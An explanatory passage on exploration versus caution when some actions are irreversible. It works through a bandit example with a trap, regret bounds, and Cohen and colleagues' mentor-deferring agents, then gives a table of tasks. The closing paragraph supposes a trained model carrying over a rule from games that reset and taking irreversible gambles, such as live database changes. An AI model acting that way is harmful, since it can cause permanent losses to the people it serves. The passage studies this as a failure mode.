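In an ordinary bandit problem, the theorem is harmless. An agent that meets this standard of optimality will at some point play the worse of two arms 50 times in a row. If the arms' average rewards differ by 0.3 per play, the agent loses 15 units of reward on average and can then return to the better arm. UCB1 doesn't meet the standard, since its guarantee covers only bandit problems.

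Adding a trap to the running example changes the best choice even for an ambiguity-neutral learner. Suppose that playing a bad arm once pays as usual but ends all later payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe arm is worth 5 in total, a good arm is worth 8, and a bad arm is worth 0.2. Surviving the first play proves that the arm is good, so the learner should try it only if

$$8p+0.2(1-p)\ge5,$$

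which requires $p$ to be at least 0.62. Without the trap, 0.16 was enough. A learner who ignores the future has a threshold of 0.5 in both versions, so patience favours exploration when the learner can recover from a mistake and caution when it cannot.

Regret guarantees fail here as well. A learner that tries a bad arm loses 0.5 per period from then on, and one that never tries a good arm loses 0.3 per period. The learner would minimize its worst-case regret over a long horizon by trying the arm with probability 3/8, but its regret would still grow by about 0.19 per period.

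Cohen and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent may stop exploring once it judges that more trials aren't worth the risk, and they consider this reasonable. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which maximizes expected reward under its beliefs but leaves exploration to a mentor, deferring more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Like the pessimistic agent, Mentee eventually matches or exceeds its mentor's performance while deferring less and less. Mentee is ambiguity-neutral, so a learner can explore cautiously without being ambiguity-averse. Mentee and the pessimistic agent both depend on a mentor that doesn't cause the disaster itself.

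### Which tasks favour exploration

Unfamiliar environments such as those in ARC-AGI-3 reward a capable learner for exploring. LaMer's results support this for tasks that allow several attempts. A more capable learner may also explore more safely if it can predict the effects of an action or test it in a simulation first. But it can usually affect more of the world, including parts it cannot restore. Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem will not disappear as AI advances, because a learner in the real world cannot keep revisiting a small set of states.

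The better approach depends on what a failed trial costs and whether the learner can get the information another way.

| Task | Cost of a failed trial | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions with automatic checking | Computing time | Try many answers and favour rare ones |
| A game that resets after each attempt | One poor attempt | Explore early and use the results later |
| Film recommendations over many rounds | One poor suggestion | Explore optimistically |
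| Changes to a live database without a backup | Permanent loss of data | Test on a copy first |
| Surgery or flying | Possibly a life | Follow a trusted mentor |

Some tasks belong in more than one row. A doctor who tries a new drug can return to the old one for the next patient, so the doctor faces an ordinary bandit problem. But the patient who received the new drug may not recover if it does harm. A learner that counts only its own future options would treat that trial as reversible.

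Training can also teach the wrong degree of caution. A model that practises the ordinary running example, with the same discount factor of 0.9, learns to try an unknown arm if its chance of being good is at least 0.16. If the model applies that rule where a bad arm ends all later payoffs, it will try arms whose chance of being good is between 0.16 and 0.62, which it should refuse. More practice in games that reset would reinforce the wrong rule. To learn the right one, the model would need practice in which mistakes have lasting consequences, and some way to recognize such situations before it acts.
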